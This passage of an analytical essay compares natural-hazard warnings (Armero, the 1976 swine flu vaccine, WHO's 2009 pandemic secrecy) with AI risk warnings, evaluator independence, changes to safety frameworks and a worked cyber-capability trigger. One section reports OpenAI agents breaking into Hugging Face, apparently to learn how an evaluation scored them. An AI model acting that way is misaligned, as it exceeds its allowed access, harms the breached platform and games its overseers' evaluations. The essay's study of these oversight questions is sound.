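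The notice doesn't account for all of this, because the country was also in a deep recession and mortgage rates were very high. Bernknopf, Brookshire and Thayer (1990), in *Earthquake and Volcano Hazard Notices*, found that the warnings reduced investment in the town but not the number of visitors. That makes sense, since a skier is exposed to the volcano for a weekend and a homeowner for decades. Bernknopf and colleagues thought that giving the probability of an eruption over time would have prevented some of the unnecessary damage.

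### The swine flu vaccination of 1976

In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, died of a flu virus similar to the one scientists at the time linked to the 1918 pandemic. Tests showed a couple of hundred others on the base had caught it. On 24 March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American, and Congress provided $135 million.

The pandemic never came. Vaccination began on 1 October and stopped on 16 December, after doctors reported cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is usually temporary but can kill. By then more than 40 million people had received the vaccine. It caused roughly one extra case per 100,000 recipients, or more than 400 in all. The government had accepted legal liability for the vaccine because insurers would not, and it paid tens of millions of dollars in compensation.

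The government commissioned a study from Richard Neustadt, a political scientist, and Harvey Fineberg, a physician. *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978) criticised officials for deciding more than they needed to in March, not for taking the threat seriously. Making the vaccine had to start at once because it takes months, but giving it to people could wait until the autumn. The plan treated the two as a single decision and set no point for reviewing the evidence.

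The difference matters under the cost-loss rule. Suppose that making the vaccine costs 1, giving it costs 2 (including side effects), and vaccination would avoid a loss of 60 in a pandemic. If the probability of a pandemic is 10%, the whole programme costs 3 and avoids an average loss of 6, so it is worth starting. Now suppose that by October nobody outside the base has caught the virus and the probability has dropped to 1%. The vaccine is already paid for, but giving it would still cost 2 and avoid an average loss of only 0.6, so it is better to store it and keep watching.

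The southern hemisphere's winter passed without a swine flu epidemic, which made it an obvious time for a review. In March, one adviser, Russell Alexander, had asked what evidence would make the government stop and stockpile the vaccine instead, but he got no real answer. Experts privately put the chance of a pandemic at 2% to 20%, but none of these estimates reached the president.

Officials joined the two decisions because a new flu virus could cross the country in weeks, while vaccinating 200 million people would take months. Waiting for an outbreak might mean vaccinating too late. This time budget is a serious argument for vaccinating some people early, but it doesn't explain why officials set no review date, since a review in August would not have delayed any injections.

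AI developers face the same two decisions. The first is whether to build safeguards against a new ability, which takes months and commits the developer to very little. The second is whether to switch those safeguards on for every user, or to withhold the model, and the developer can decide this later with better evidence. A developer that announces both decisions at once should also announce the date when it will reconsider the second.

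### Nevado del Ruiz

In Colombia, fear of a false alarm contributed to far more deaths than any of these false alarms caused. Nevado del Ruiz, an ice-capped volcano, had been restless for about a year when it erupted on the night of 13 November 1985. The eruption was fairly small, but it melted part of the ice and sent mudflows down the valleys. One buried the town of Armero about two and a half hours later. Around 23,000 people died, most of them in Armero.

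A hazard map from early October 1985 had shown the town of Armero in the path of mudflows. Ash fell there on the afternoon of the disaster, and people heard messages telling them to stay calm. High ground was within walking distance. Barry Voight, a geologist who reconstructed the events in *The 1985 Nevado del Ruiz Volcano Catastrophe* (1990), blamed a long series of human errors. He concluded that officials put off acting until the last possible minute because they did not want to accept the economic or political harm of an early evacuation or a false alarm. Communications then failed, and it was too late.

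The calculation for Armero is very different from L'Aquila's. About 29,000 people lived in Armero. At €100 each, the price assumed for L'Aquila, moving them out for a night would have cost €2.9 million and could have saved some 20,000 lives. If preventing one death is worth €3 million, a night's evacuation pays for itself at a probability of about 1 in 20,000. The authorities would have been justified in evacuating the town every night for months, even though only the last evacuation would have been needed. Fewer than one resident in 200 died in L'Aquila, compared with about two in three in Armero, and that difference affects the result much more than the probability does.

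A government that fears false alarms can make each one less disruptive instead of trying to have fewer of them. The people of Armero would not have left every night for months, but they could have rehearsed the walk uphill once, and officials could have agreed in advance to evacuate as soon as ash fell or a call came from the next valley.

### Three AI warnings

Developers and governments have issued AI warnings for long enough to have a small record of their own.

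OpenAI announced a text-writing model called GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only a small version. The company feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. Some researchers accused it of seeking publicity, and others complained that outsiders could not check its results. By August, two computer science graduates from Brown University had built and released their own copy, using about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI published larger versions in stages and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

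As a warning about GPT-2, this was a false alarm. It did little harm, since it only delayed some research by nine months and the company had planned its reviews from the start. The danger it described arrived a few years later, when much stronger models made convincing spam and fake articles easy to produce. Critics of later warnings have still often brought up GPT-2, which shows that the cry-wolf effect occurs even among people who follow AI closely.

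Anthropic gave a more specific reason when it limited Mythos to selected defenders in April 2026. It said the model could find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software, and that other developers' models would soon be able to do the same. AISLE, a security company, objected that small, freely available models could spot some of the same flaws. But AISLE had shown those models the relevant code, and finding that code is a large part of the work. VulnCheck later criticized Anthropic for overwhelming maintainers with findings of limited importance.

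The claim about ability has held up well, given the thousands of flaws that Anthropic has since confirmed. The claim about harm is harder to judge. Attackers have used two of the 442 flaws that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic's work, when the general rate of about 1.4% would predict six. Chance alone would produce two or fewer about one time in twenty. The restricted release may also have let defenders act first, or the flaws may have been too recent or less useful to criminals.

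In June 2026 the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that major AI cyberattacks were months away. "Months" set no deadline, and a sceptic could fairly ask what would count as "major". The following month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's August 2026 investigation found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how an evaluation was scoring them. Whether the warning was correct depends on whether it covered an attack that no person had ordered.

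*Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, November 2026) reports that more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributed most of the surge to AI. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, so the number exploited rose with the total, though a sceptic might take the steady share as a sign that AI had added paperwork but no danger.

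But the total number of flaws has doubled, so if the share exploited held steady at 1.4%, attackers would have used about 1,400 of this year's flaws, compared with fewer than 700 of last year's. That means more work for defenders, but it isn't evidence of a major attack, because one exploited flaw can affect three companies or three million. Six months after the Five Eyes warning, the fairest verdict is that it was partly right but too vague to judge further.

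### Scoring a warning that may have worked

Evacuating people in Guadeloupe could not stop La Soufrière from erupting, so the absence of a major eruption showed that the alarm was false. Restricting an AI model can prevent the harm that the developer warned about, so a year without harm is weaker evidence that the warning was wrong. If the developer always counts such a year as a success, its warnings can never be found wrong, and if critics always count it as a false alarm, they will dismiss precautions that worked.

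One way to judge whether a precaution prevented a disaster is to look at places it did not reach. About four-fifths of Americans never had the 1976 vaccine, and they didn't catch swine flu either, so the vaccine cannot explain why no pandemic came. The same test works for GPT-2, because both the Brown graduates' copy and the full model became public without the predicted wave of abuse. For Mythos, the test will come when somebody releases a model of similar ability with weaker controls. If criminals then do little with it, and better-defended software isn't the reason, Anthropic's warning will look exaggerated.

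Developers can also make their warnings easier to score by giving two forecasts, one with the precaution and one without. An invented example might read:

> If we released this model to everyone without filters, we think there is a 30% chance that criminals would use it within six months to cause more than $1 billion in damage. With access limited to vetted defenders, we think the chance is 3%. We will publish a review on 1 June.

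Only the second forecast can be checked directly. But a developer that must also publish the first has to state how much good it expects the restriction to do, and outsiders can compare that figure with what happens to similar models elsewhere. The forecast also specifies what counts as harm and when the period ends, which the Five Eyes warning did not specify.

A warning about a model's dangerous ability needs separate scores for whether the model had the ability and whether harm followed. If later tests show that the model never had the ability, the warning was wrong, no matter how little harm occurred that year. If the ability was real, the developer can count the misuse attempts that its filters blocked, although some would have failed anyway. The more attempts the filters blocked, the more a year with little harm looks like a success.

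Even then, the outcome of one warning is little evidence of whether a developer's probabilities are accurate. If a developer gives twenty independent warnings, each of a 10% danger, and its probabilities are exactly right, two of the dangers should occur on average, but there is a 12% chance that none will.

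## Keeping the people who warn independent and believed

An AI developer can publish careful forecasts and still be ignored if people suspect its motives. In 2009 and 2010, critics accused WHO of letting drug companies influence its decision to declare a pandemic. Nobody has shown that any company did, but WHO's secrecy made the accusation plausible and hard to rebut.

### WHO's unnamed advisers

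Before declaring an international emergency, WHO's director-general has to consult an Emergency Committee of outside experts. Margaret Chan appointed one in April 2009, which had 15 members according to WHO's Review Committee. The only member whose name was public was the chair, John Mackenzie, an Australian professor of infectious diseases. WHO usually names its expert advisers when they finish their work, which often takes a day, but this committee served for more than 15 months.

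WHO published the names on 10 August 2010, when it declared the pandemic over. It also disclosed that five members and an adviser to the committee had declared potential conflicts of interest. WHO had not considered any of these conflicts serious enough to exclude anyone.

Mackenzie defended the secrecy. He had advised WHO during the SARS outbreak and had seen drug companies, makers of diagnostic tests and governments put pressure on experts. But the clearest pressure on record in 2009 came openly from governments. He recalled that several countries at WHO's annual assembly in May made "quite an impassioned plea" not to move to Phase 6 without good evidence of sustained spread elsewhere.

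The Review Committee asked the members for their views, and eight of them and the adviser replied. Five of the nine wanted names disclosed, and none had noticed pressure from third parties. Some thought WHO had declared Phase 6 too late, and none thought it had done so too early.

Anonymity also exposed other people to blame. WHO's standing group of vaccine advisers published its members' names, so journalists assumed it had advised on the pandemic phases, which it had not. Its chair, David Salisbury, said members suffered "unfair personal abuse" as a result.

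On 29 April 2009 Chan replaced a scheduled meeting of the full committee with a call to its chair, vice-chair and rapporteur, then moved to Phase 5. She had the power to decide alone, but the smaller call also made WHO harder to defend, because it was harder to say that the whole committee had supported the move.

WHO held daily briefings at first, and at the peak in May more than 45 communications officers were answering questions. In mid-June, days after declaring Phase 6, it disbanded that team, leaving three full-time staff, and stopped holding routine press conferences on the pandemic. Critics began to question its motives in July, and WHO did not respond until 3 December. Chan and her staff said they could not have kept up the earlier effort. That is believable, but a weekly briefing would have needed far fewer than 45 people.

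### The charges and the verdict

In June 2010 the *BMJ*, a medical journal, published a joint investigation with the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. In *WHO and the pandemic flu “conspiracies”*, Cohen and Carter (2010) said they had found evidence that raised "troubling questions about how WHO managed conflicts of interest". Their main example was WHO's 2004 guidance on antiviral drugs, which advised countries to stockpile the drugs if they planned to use them in a pandemic. Fred Hayden, who wrote the guidance, confirmed that Roche, which makes one of the drugs, was paying him for lectures and consultancy at the time. He said experts had filled out declaration forms for the meeting behind the guidance. WHO did not publish the declarations, and Chan's office refused to release them when the journalists asked.

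Cohen and Carter also asked whether vaccine makers had supporters on the secret committee. They identified three members besides Mackenzie. One had received $3,000 in speaker's fees from a vaccine maker in 2009, and the other two reported no personal conflicts.

The journal's editor, Fiona Godlee, went further in an accompanying editorial, *Conflicts of interest and pandemic flu* (2010). She thought it mattered that companies should have had no sway over WHO's main decisions, and wrote that the investigation had found this was "far from the case". That overstates the evidence, because Cohen and Carter had shown that some advisers had industry ties and that WHO had not disclosed them, but not that the ties changed a decision.

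Flynn, who investigated for the Council of Europe, was more careful on this point. He reported "grave shortcomings" in transparency, which had "generated concerns about the possible influence of the pharmaceutical industry". He complained that because WHO would not release the names and interests, anyone studying the matter had to depend entirely on investigative journalism. He feared people would lose confidence in health advice just before a deadlier disease arrived.

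Chan answered the *BMJ* in a letter that Mara (2010) quotes in *WHO’s Chan Responds To Allegations Of Misconduct On Flu Pandemic*: "At no time, not for one second, did commercial interests enter my decision-making." Nobody outside WHO could check this while it kept the names secret.

The Review Committee was able to interview staff, advisers and company representatives and read internal documents, and it found "no evidence of malfeasance". It added that no critic had produced direct evidence of commercial influence. In its view, critics had underestimated a simpler motive, public health officials' habit of erring on the side of safety.

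This finding deserves more weight than most reports of "no evidence" because the review committee had searched thoroughly. It would deserve even more if WHO had not appointed the committee. Cohen and Carter pointed out that 13 of the original 29 reviewers were on the same roster of experts that WHO had used to pick the Emergency Committee. Mackenzie himself was a reviewer at first but resigned before the review was finished. Harvey Fineberg, who had co-written the critical study of the 1976 swine flu vaccination, chaired the review.

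The reviewers understood why WHO had wanted to protect its advisers, but concluded that anonymity "paradoxically fed suspicions that the Organization had something to hide". They recommended that WHO:

- publish each member's name, background and relevant interests when proposing the appointment, and let the public comment during a probationary period;
- set clear standards for which conflicts disqualify an expert and when it may make an exception;
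- invite the whole committee to all its major deliberations;
- appoint an ethics officer;
- track and archive changes to its web pages, after the silent edit of May 2009;
- admit mistakes, and answer unfounded accusations vigorously.

The discussions would stay confidential so that members could speak freely. WHO has since published the membership of its emergency committees, including the one for COVID-19.

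Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it. Fineberg told the *BMJ* that for experts whose judgement influences policy, "revealing is not enough". Karl Nicholson, a flu specialist who had consulted for drug companies, replied that people with conflicts have some of the most relevant knowledge. Godlee seems right that officials can consult such experts but should keep them out of the decision.

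### What happened to trust in France

The damage is clearest in France, because the same national survey had asked about vaccination in 2000 and 2005. Peretti-Watel, Verger and colleagues (2013), in *Dramatic change in public attitudes towards vaccination*, compared those results with interviews from October 2009 to June 2010. The share of adults with an unfavourable view of vaccination in general had risen from under 10% to 38%.

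The survey also asked people which vaccines they opposed, without suggesting any. The table shows the answers of those unfavourable to vaccination, converted to shares of all adults.

| | 2000 | 2005 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable to vaccination in general | 8.5% | 9.6% | 38.2% |
| – and opposed to every vaccine | 1.9% | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| – and named measles, mumps and rubella | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
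| – and named hepatitis B | 2.0% | 3.6% | 4.6% |
| – and named the pandemic vaccine | – | – | 19.1% |

The number of people who rejected every vaccine had hardly changed. The share who named the pandemic vaccine equals about two-thirds of the increase in opposition to vaccination since 2005. Many people who told the interviewer they were against vaccination were probably thinking only of the pandemic vaccine, which was in the news.

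Even so, the change outlasted the pandemic. *Extension of French vaccination mandates* reports that almost 25% were still unfavourable in 2016, and attributes the original rise mainly to the controversy over the 2009 campaign. Vaccination against seasonal flu rose modestly in most at-risk groups during the pandemic but fell the following winter, according to *Trends in seasonal influenza vaccine coverage of target groups in France*.

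WHO's alert can explain only part of the low uptake of the pandemic vaccine, because uptake varied between countries that had all received the same alert. *Attitudes of the General Public and General Practitioners in Five Countries* (Blank, Bonnelye and colleagues, 2012) found that 41% of American adults had been vaccinated by that winter, compared with 13% in Mexico, 12% in France and China, and 11% in Germany.

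French officials vaccinated people in special centres and left out family doctors, who normally give most flu vaccinations. *Pandemic Influenza (A/H1N1) Vaccine Uptake among French Private General Practitioners* reports that they did this because the vaccine came in multidose packs, central records were easier to keep, and they expected doctors to be overwhelmed with patients. Vaux, Van Cauteren and colleagues (2011), in *Influenza vaccination coverage against seasonal and pandemic influenza*, suggest that the centres may have been a key reason for the low uptake, along with doubts about a vaccine that regulators had fast-tracked. Only a third of French people thought the disease was severe. Those who didn't were largely right, so some refusals showed good judgement about the illness rather than distrust of the people warning about it.

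The timing of opposition to vaccination doesn't settle the matter either. Opposition was 31% in October, before mass vaccination began. It peaked at about 41% in December and January, when French media were sharply criticising WHO and the government for exaggerating the threat, and fell back to 31% by June. Peretti-Watel and colleagues had no data between 2005 and October 2009, so they could not tell when the rise began, and they thought the pandemic might not be its only cause. The survey had no question about the Emergency Committee. The committee's secrecy probably helped the critics, but nobody knows how many people it put off vaccination.

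### Two opposite suspicions about AI companies

AI companies start with less trust than WHO had. In a Pew Research Center report of April 2025, 59% of American adults had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or none in the government to regulate it effectively. AI experts were nearly as doubtful, at 55% and 53%. A Pew survey of 25 countries that October found that a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. In a Gallup poll the same year, 72% of Americans wanted independent experts to test AI for safety, far more than wanted companies to do the testing. These polls all predate the AI incidents of summer 2026, so they don't measure how those incidents affected trust.

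Some critics think AI companies exaggerate danger. Warning that a model is dangerously capable also advertises its abilities to customers, and it can encourage rules that only large companies can afford to follow. In October 2025 David Sacks, a technology investor who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The state laws described earlier fit this theory poorly, since their main duties fall on large developers.

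Other critics think the companies say too little. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind said in an open letter that AI companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". Australia's government didn't learn of the Medicare breach for months, which is the kind of delay the signers were worried about.

Both suspicions can be right about the same company, because some warnings help its business and others hurt it. The warning "Our model can find flaws that experts missed" could also be used to sell the model, unlike "Our agents broke into another company's servers." A company can therefore be expected to announce its models' abilities quickly and report its own failures slowly. Outsiders should check both but look hardest for the failures, because a company that exaggerates an ability at least draws attention to the claim.

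A company's warning is more likely to be sincere if the company gives something up by issuing it. When Anthropic withheld Mythos from general sale, it gave up revenue, though it also gained publicity. A warning deserves more doubt if the company gives up nothing and asks for favourable legislation at the same time. Such a warning may still be true, but only a test of the model can show whether it is.

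### The dismissals at OpenAI

People inside a company often learn of a danger first, so the company's warnings depend on what they feel free to say. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". Kelvin Chan's Associated Press article, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), gives both sides' accounts.

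OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what information was involved.

The researchers dispute this. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job and he was given no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes the company fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". The letter also said that OpenAI's messages about the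 dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

The public evidence doesn't show which account is right, and both could be partly true. Someone doing safety work in good faith can still break a confidentiality rule, and a company can enforce that rule more strictly when the disclosure embarrasses it. OpenAI may have sound legal reasons for saying little about former employees, but its silence, like WHO's in 2009, leaves everyone else guessing. The remaining staff most need an explanation, because an engineer whom METR questions next month can't tell from the phrase "handling sensitive information" which answers might end their career.

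An outside reviewer with access to the investigation file could settle much of this without publishing anything confidential, as the Review Committee did for WHO. For future investigations, the company and the evaluator could agree in writing before any interviews on what staff may disclose. Staff who kept to those terms would be safe from discipline.

### What outside evaluators can see and publish

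METR can investigate only what a developer lets it see. It says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, which removes one conflict of interest, but it still depends on them for access to unreleased models. A harsh report could make a developer less likely to grant access again.

The terms OpenAI has given METR have varied. METR had about three weeks with OpenAI's o3 model before its release in April 2025. For GPT-5 that August, OpenAI also let METR read the model's reasoning (the working notes it writes before answering) and answered questions about the model's training. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report before publication. METR disclosed this condition so readers could take it into account, but they could not know whether OpenAI had asked it to remove anything.

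The 2026 Hugging Face investigation went further than a model test because METR was examining a failure that had already happened. METR published a detailed report in late August, about a month after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting METR, but METR's access depended on that invitation. In their letter, the three researchers urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors inside the company.

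Unlike a volcano observatory, an AI evaluator may depend on the developer it evaluates for access and permission to publish. A contract that fixes its access for several years could make it more independent, because the developer could not end that access over one unwelcome report. The developer could still ask for deletions, since some details would help attackers, but the evaluator would mark each deletion in the text and say whether it changed the conclusions. The evaluator should also be free to state what it asked for and did not get, which is often the most useful information in such a report.

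### Changing the rules as a model approaches them

Developers have repeatedly revised their safety frameworks shortly before those frameworks would have required something difficult.

| Date | Revision | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI stops tracking persuasion as a severe risk. It may also adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable ones | OpenAI had said in February that its models were close to the High level in biology |
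| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic no longer requires its ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model | It releases Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 eight days later |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to stop training if its safeguards fall behind | It restricts Mythos to selected defenders in April |
| August to November 2026 | OpenAI redrafts its framework and adds safety cases and more internal reviews | It declares Astra Critical for cybersecurity on 1 September |

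The first three revisions gave the companies more freedom, while the additions OpenAI published in November 2026 made its rules stricter. The timing looks suspicious, but it could be innocent, because a developer learns most about a threshold when it has to apply it. An employee with legitimate access to a model really is very hard to stop. But a promise also becomes hard to keep when the threshold applies, so outsiders can't tell whether the company has learned something or is no longer willing to honor it.

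Anthropic explained its change of February 2026 by arguing that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. That is a serious argument, but it applied equally in 2023, when the company made the promise, so a convincing explanation must include what has changed since. Anthropic's answer was partly that it had hoped other companies and governments would adopt similar limits, and too few had.

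Explanations can also be incomplete. OpenAI published a list of changes with its April 2025 framework, but Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, noticed that the list left out a reduction in the testing of fine-tuned models (versions given extra training for a particular use). He could find the omission only because the 2023 version of the framework was still available.

People are more likely to believe a revision if the developer does four things:

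- **Notice.** It publishes the draft several weeks before the change takes effect. A model already in testing stays under whichever version is stricter.
- **Reasons.** It explains each change, says whether the rule has become looser or stricter, and shows how its last few models would have fared under both versions.
- **Old text.** It keeps every earlier version public and dated, with the differences marked. Anthropic already keeps its earlier versions online.
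- **Outside review.** Somebody with access to the relevant test results publishes an opinion that the company cannot edit.

Anthropic's change of May 2025 would have failed the test of notice. Under the stricter-version rule, the company would have had to protect Opus 4 against sophisticated insiders, delay its release, or admit publicly that it could not meet its own standard. Admitting this would have been embarrassing, but it would have given people accurate information about the model's security.

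Weeks of notice would be dangerous if a developer had just discovered that its safeguards were too weak, so it should be free to tighten a rule the same day and explain afterwards. The waiting period should apply only when it wants to loosen a rule.

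## A worked AI trigger, and where the comparison with natural hazards fails

Notice periods and outside review protect a threshold only if it is written precisely enough to check. The example here is a trigger for AI models that can attack computer systems. Many of its numbers are assumptions, marked as such, and a designer with better numbers should replace them.

### The measure and the danger level

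The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures hacking ability with a "time horizon". Its testers estimate how long each hacking task takes a human expert, then find the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example. The 16 minutes is a measure of task difficulty, based on the time a human expert would need. The model itself usually works several times faster than a person, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

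The danger level here is assumed to be an 80% horizon of 160 hours, about a month of full-time expert work. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) looked for abilities with a substantial likelihood of causing more than $10 billion in damage, or some real likelihood of causing more than $100 billion. The two cyber abilities on the resulting list are dramatically faster discovery or exploitation of valuable new flaws, and a dramatic boost to the hacking programme of a state with moderate resources. Nobody has shown that an AI with a 160-hour horizon would have either ability.

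Karnofsky would narrow that gap with "limit evals", the hardest tests anyone could run in principle, designed to resemble the feared act as closely as possible. One recent test comes fairly close. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models broke into a simulated network that had stronger security controls than earlier tests and no planted way in. With their cyber safeguards switched off, they succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

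The time-horizon tests can't yet measure horizons as long as 160 hours. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. METR considers its own measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Japan's seismologists had the same problem in 2011, when the shaking exceeded the range of their best instruments. Assuming ten new 160-hour tasks, each timed with three experts, the timing would take 4,800 hours of skilled work. Until such tasks exist, a model that completes nearly all of the longest existing tasks should count as having reached the trigger.

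### The eight-month budget

The time budget used for tsunamis also works here, with months in place of minutes. We assume up to 2 months until the next test, 1 month to confirm the result, 1 to decide and 4 for defenders to act, for a total of up to 8 months. If we also assume that ability doubles every 4 months, it grows fourfold in 8 months, so the trigger should be set at a quarter of the danger level, or 40 hours.

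Scores may also understate ability. If they do so by a factor of 1.5 (assumption), a model that can handle 40-hour tasks will score only about 27 hours. The trigger therefore has to be set at a score of 27 hours, which is 17% of the danger level. The next table shows the worst case, in which a developer's best model passes the trigger the day after a test.

| Month | Event | True ability | Score |
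|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Model passes the trigger unnoticed | 40 hours | 27 hours |
| 2 | Next test shows it | 57 hours | 38 hours |
| 3 | A second team confirms it | 67 hours | 45 hours |
| 4 | Officials decide and tell defenders | 80 hours | 53 hours |
| 8 | Defenders finish | 160 hours | 107 hours |

A month is enough to confirm a result, since METR says one of its time-horizon evaluations typically takes at least one to two weeks. Four months for defenders seems optimistic, because maintainers have been slow to fix the flaws Anthropic reported to them.

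The factor of 1.5 is harder to defend. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes) so that it can compare models over time, but it acknowledges that this understates what they can do. In its simulated networks it allows up to 100 million tokens, and it thinks even more would help. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's software results and found that counting failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, close to the assumed factor. But a systematic error in the human timings could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If scores were too low by that factor, the trigger would have to fire at 17 hours.

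Scores may instead be too high. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on real work inside AI companies. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold error is about five doublings, so the trigger would fire some 20 months early. The gap is probably smaller for hacking than for research, because a criminal can try a thousand companies and rob whichever one the model gets into, while a researcher has to finish the project at hand.

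As a rough check against events, suppose that in April 2026 Mythos Preview's horizon was 12 hours, the length of AISI's longest task, and that scores then doubled every four months. The best models would have reached 27 hours around the start of September, when OpenAI declared that Astra had met its Critical threshold. The match is partly luck, since the inputs are round numbers, but it suggests that a trigger of this kind is already late for the strongest models. It could still be useful for developers who are further behind, or for a higher danger level.

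### Rerunning the sum with other numbers

In general, over the time needed, *T*, ability grows by a factor of 2 raised to the power *T*/*D*, where *D* is the doubling time. The trigger is the danger level divided by that factor, and then by 1.5.

METR's fit for software tasks since 2023 put the doubling time at about 129 days in October 2026, with a 95% range of 104 to 158 days, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. For hacking tasks, AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months in February 2026. Lyptus Research found that the doubling time for these tasks has been 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

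| Case | Doubling time | Time needed | Trigger | Trigger if scores are 1.5 times too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 4 months | 8 months | 25% | 17% (27 hours) |
| METR's software trend | 129 days | 8 months | 27% | 18% (29 hours) |
| AISI's hacking trend | 4.7 months | 8 months | 31% | 20% (33 hours) |
| Lyptus's hacking trend | 5.7 months | 8 months | 38% | 25% (40 hours) |
| Defenders act twice as fast | 4 months | 6 months | 35% | 24% (38 hours) |
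| Every step twice as fast | 4 months | 4 months | 50% | 33% (53 hours) |
| Tests six months apart | 4 months | 12 months | 13% | 8% (13 hours) |
| Defenders need a year | 4 months | 16 months | 6% | 4% (7 hours) |

The uncertainty in METR's doubling time hardly changes the answer, since the ends of its range put the trigger at 13% and 23%. The speed of the response matters more, and people can change it, unlike the doubling time. The easiest improvement is to test more often. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models are behind the best, requires a full evaluation at least every six months, or whenever a model uses four times as much effective training compute as the last one tested. Testing every two months instead doubles the score at which the trigger can safely fire.

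Defenders could plausibly do some of the work twice as fast. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that AI may let them work faster and at a larger scale, though the new tools may introduce vulnerabilities of their own. Software maintainers would still have to check each repair.

Doublings are also not all equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A doubling time calculated while models were crossing the easier range may overstate the speed of later progress. ErnestScribbler's doubling times were more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

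None of these cases allows for a sudden jump. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both scored well above AISI's trend, and a later version of Mythos Preview did better than the one AISI first tested. If a new model scores four times as high as the last, the whole eight months are lost at once, and the developer can regain that time only by holding back the model.

### Two levels, each with its own bar

The first level should trigger steps that cost little and are easy to undo. The developer limits the model's strongest hacking functions to vetted defenders, tests the model every month, and warns the national cyber agency and the maintainers of the most widely used software. OpenAI has already restricted access in this way by releasing GPT-5.5 Cyber only to security professionals, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. Organisations that rely on the software can prepare too. When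 AISI published the Zero Energy result, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told them to expose less to the internet and to install security updates within hours, as KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports.

The second level covers steps that are expensive or hard to reverse, such as withholding the whole model, pausing further training or taking vulnerable public services offline.

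The cost-loss rule requires a threshold for *p* at each level. Here *p* is the probability that attackers will use models of this ability to cause $10 billion of damage within a year if nobody takes the step. Every figure in this table is an assumption.

| | Score | Cost of the steps | Further loss avoided | Bar for *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 27 hours | $50 million | $5 billion | 1% |
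| Level 2 | 53 hours | $1 billion | $4 billion | 25% |

The benefit of Level 2 is only the loss it prevents beyond what Level 1 would have prevented. If an attack would do $100 billion of damage and the steps prevented the same shares of it, the bars would fall to 0.1% and 2.5%. If each false alarm led 2% of defenders to ignore the next warning (assumption), it would add an expected $100 million to the cost of Level 1 and raise the Level 1 bar to 3%.

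The score determines when somebody has to estimate the probability, and that estimate determines whether to act. This partly settles the volcanologists' dispute over levels and probabilities. At Level 1 the steps start automatically unless the assessors can show that *p* is below the threshold, while at Level 2 nothing happens unless they estimate that *p* is above it.

Level 2 can wait for a higher score because a developer can withhold a model far faster than the world can repair its software. Level 2 needs four months, assuming one month each to test, confirm, decide and act. But in the worst case, a model's score reaches 53 hours in month 4, just as officials announce Level 1. The alert at Pinatubo went from Level 3 to Level 5 in four days, so a designer shouldn't count on a quiet period between levels.

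### Who sets the level, and how it comes down

The developer runs the first test and an outside evaluator repeats it. A public body then sets the level, because the developer has money at stake. In Britain, AISI could set the level and the NCSC could warn defenders, as it did on 1 December in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. The developer carries out the Level 1 steps and may always do more. Only a regulator named in advance can order the Level 2 steps, and the order lapses after eight weeks unless renewed (assumption).

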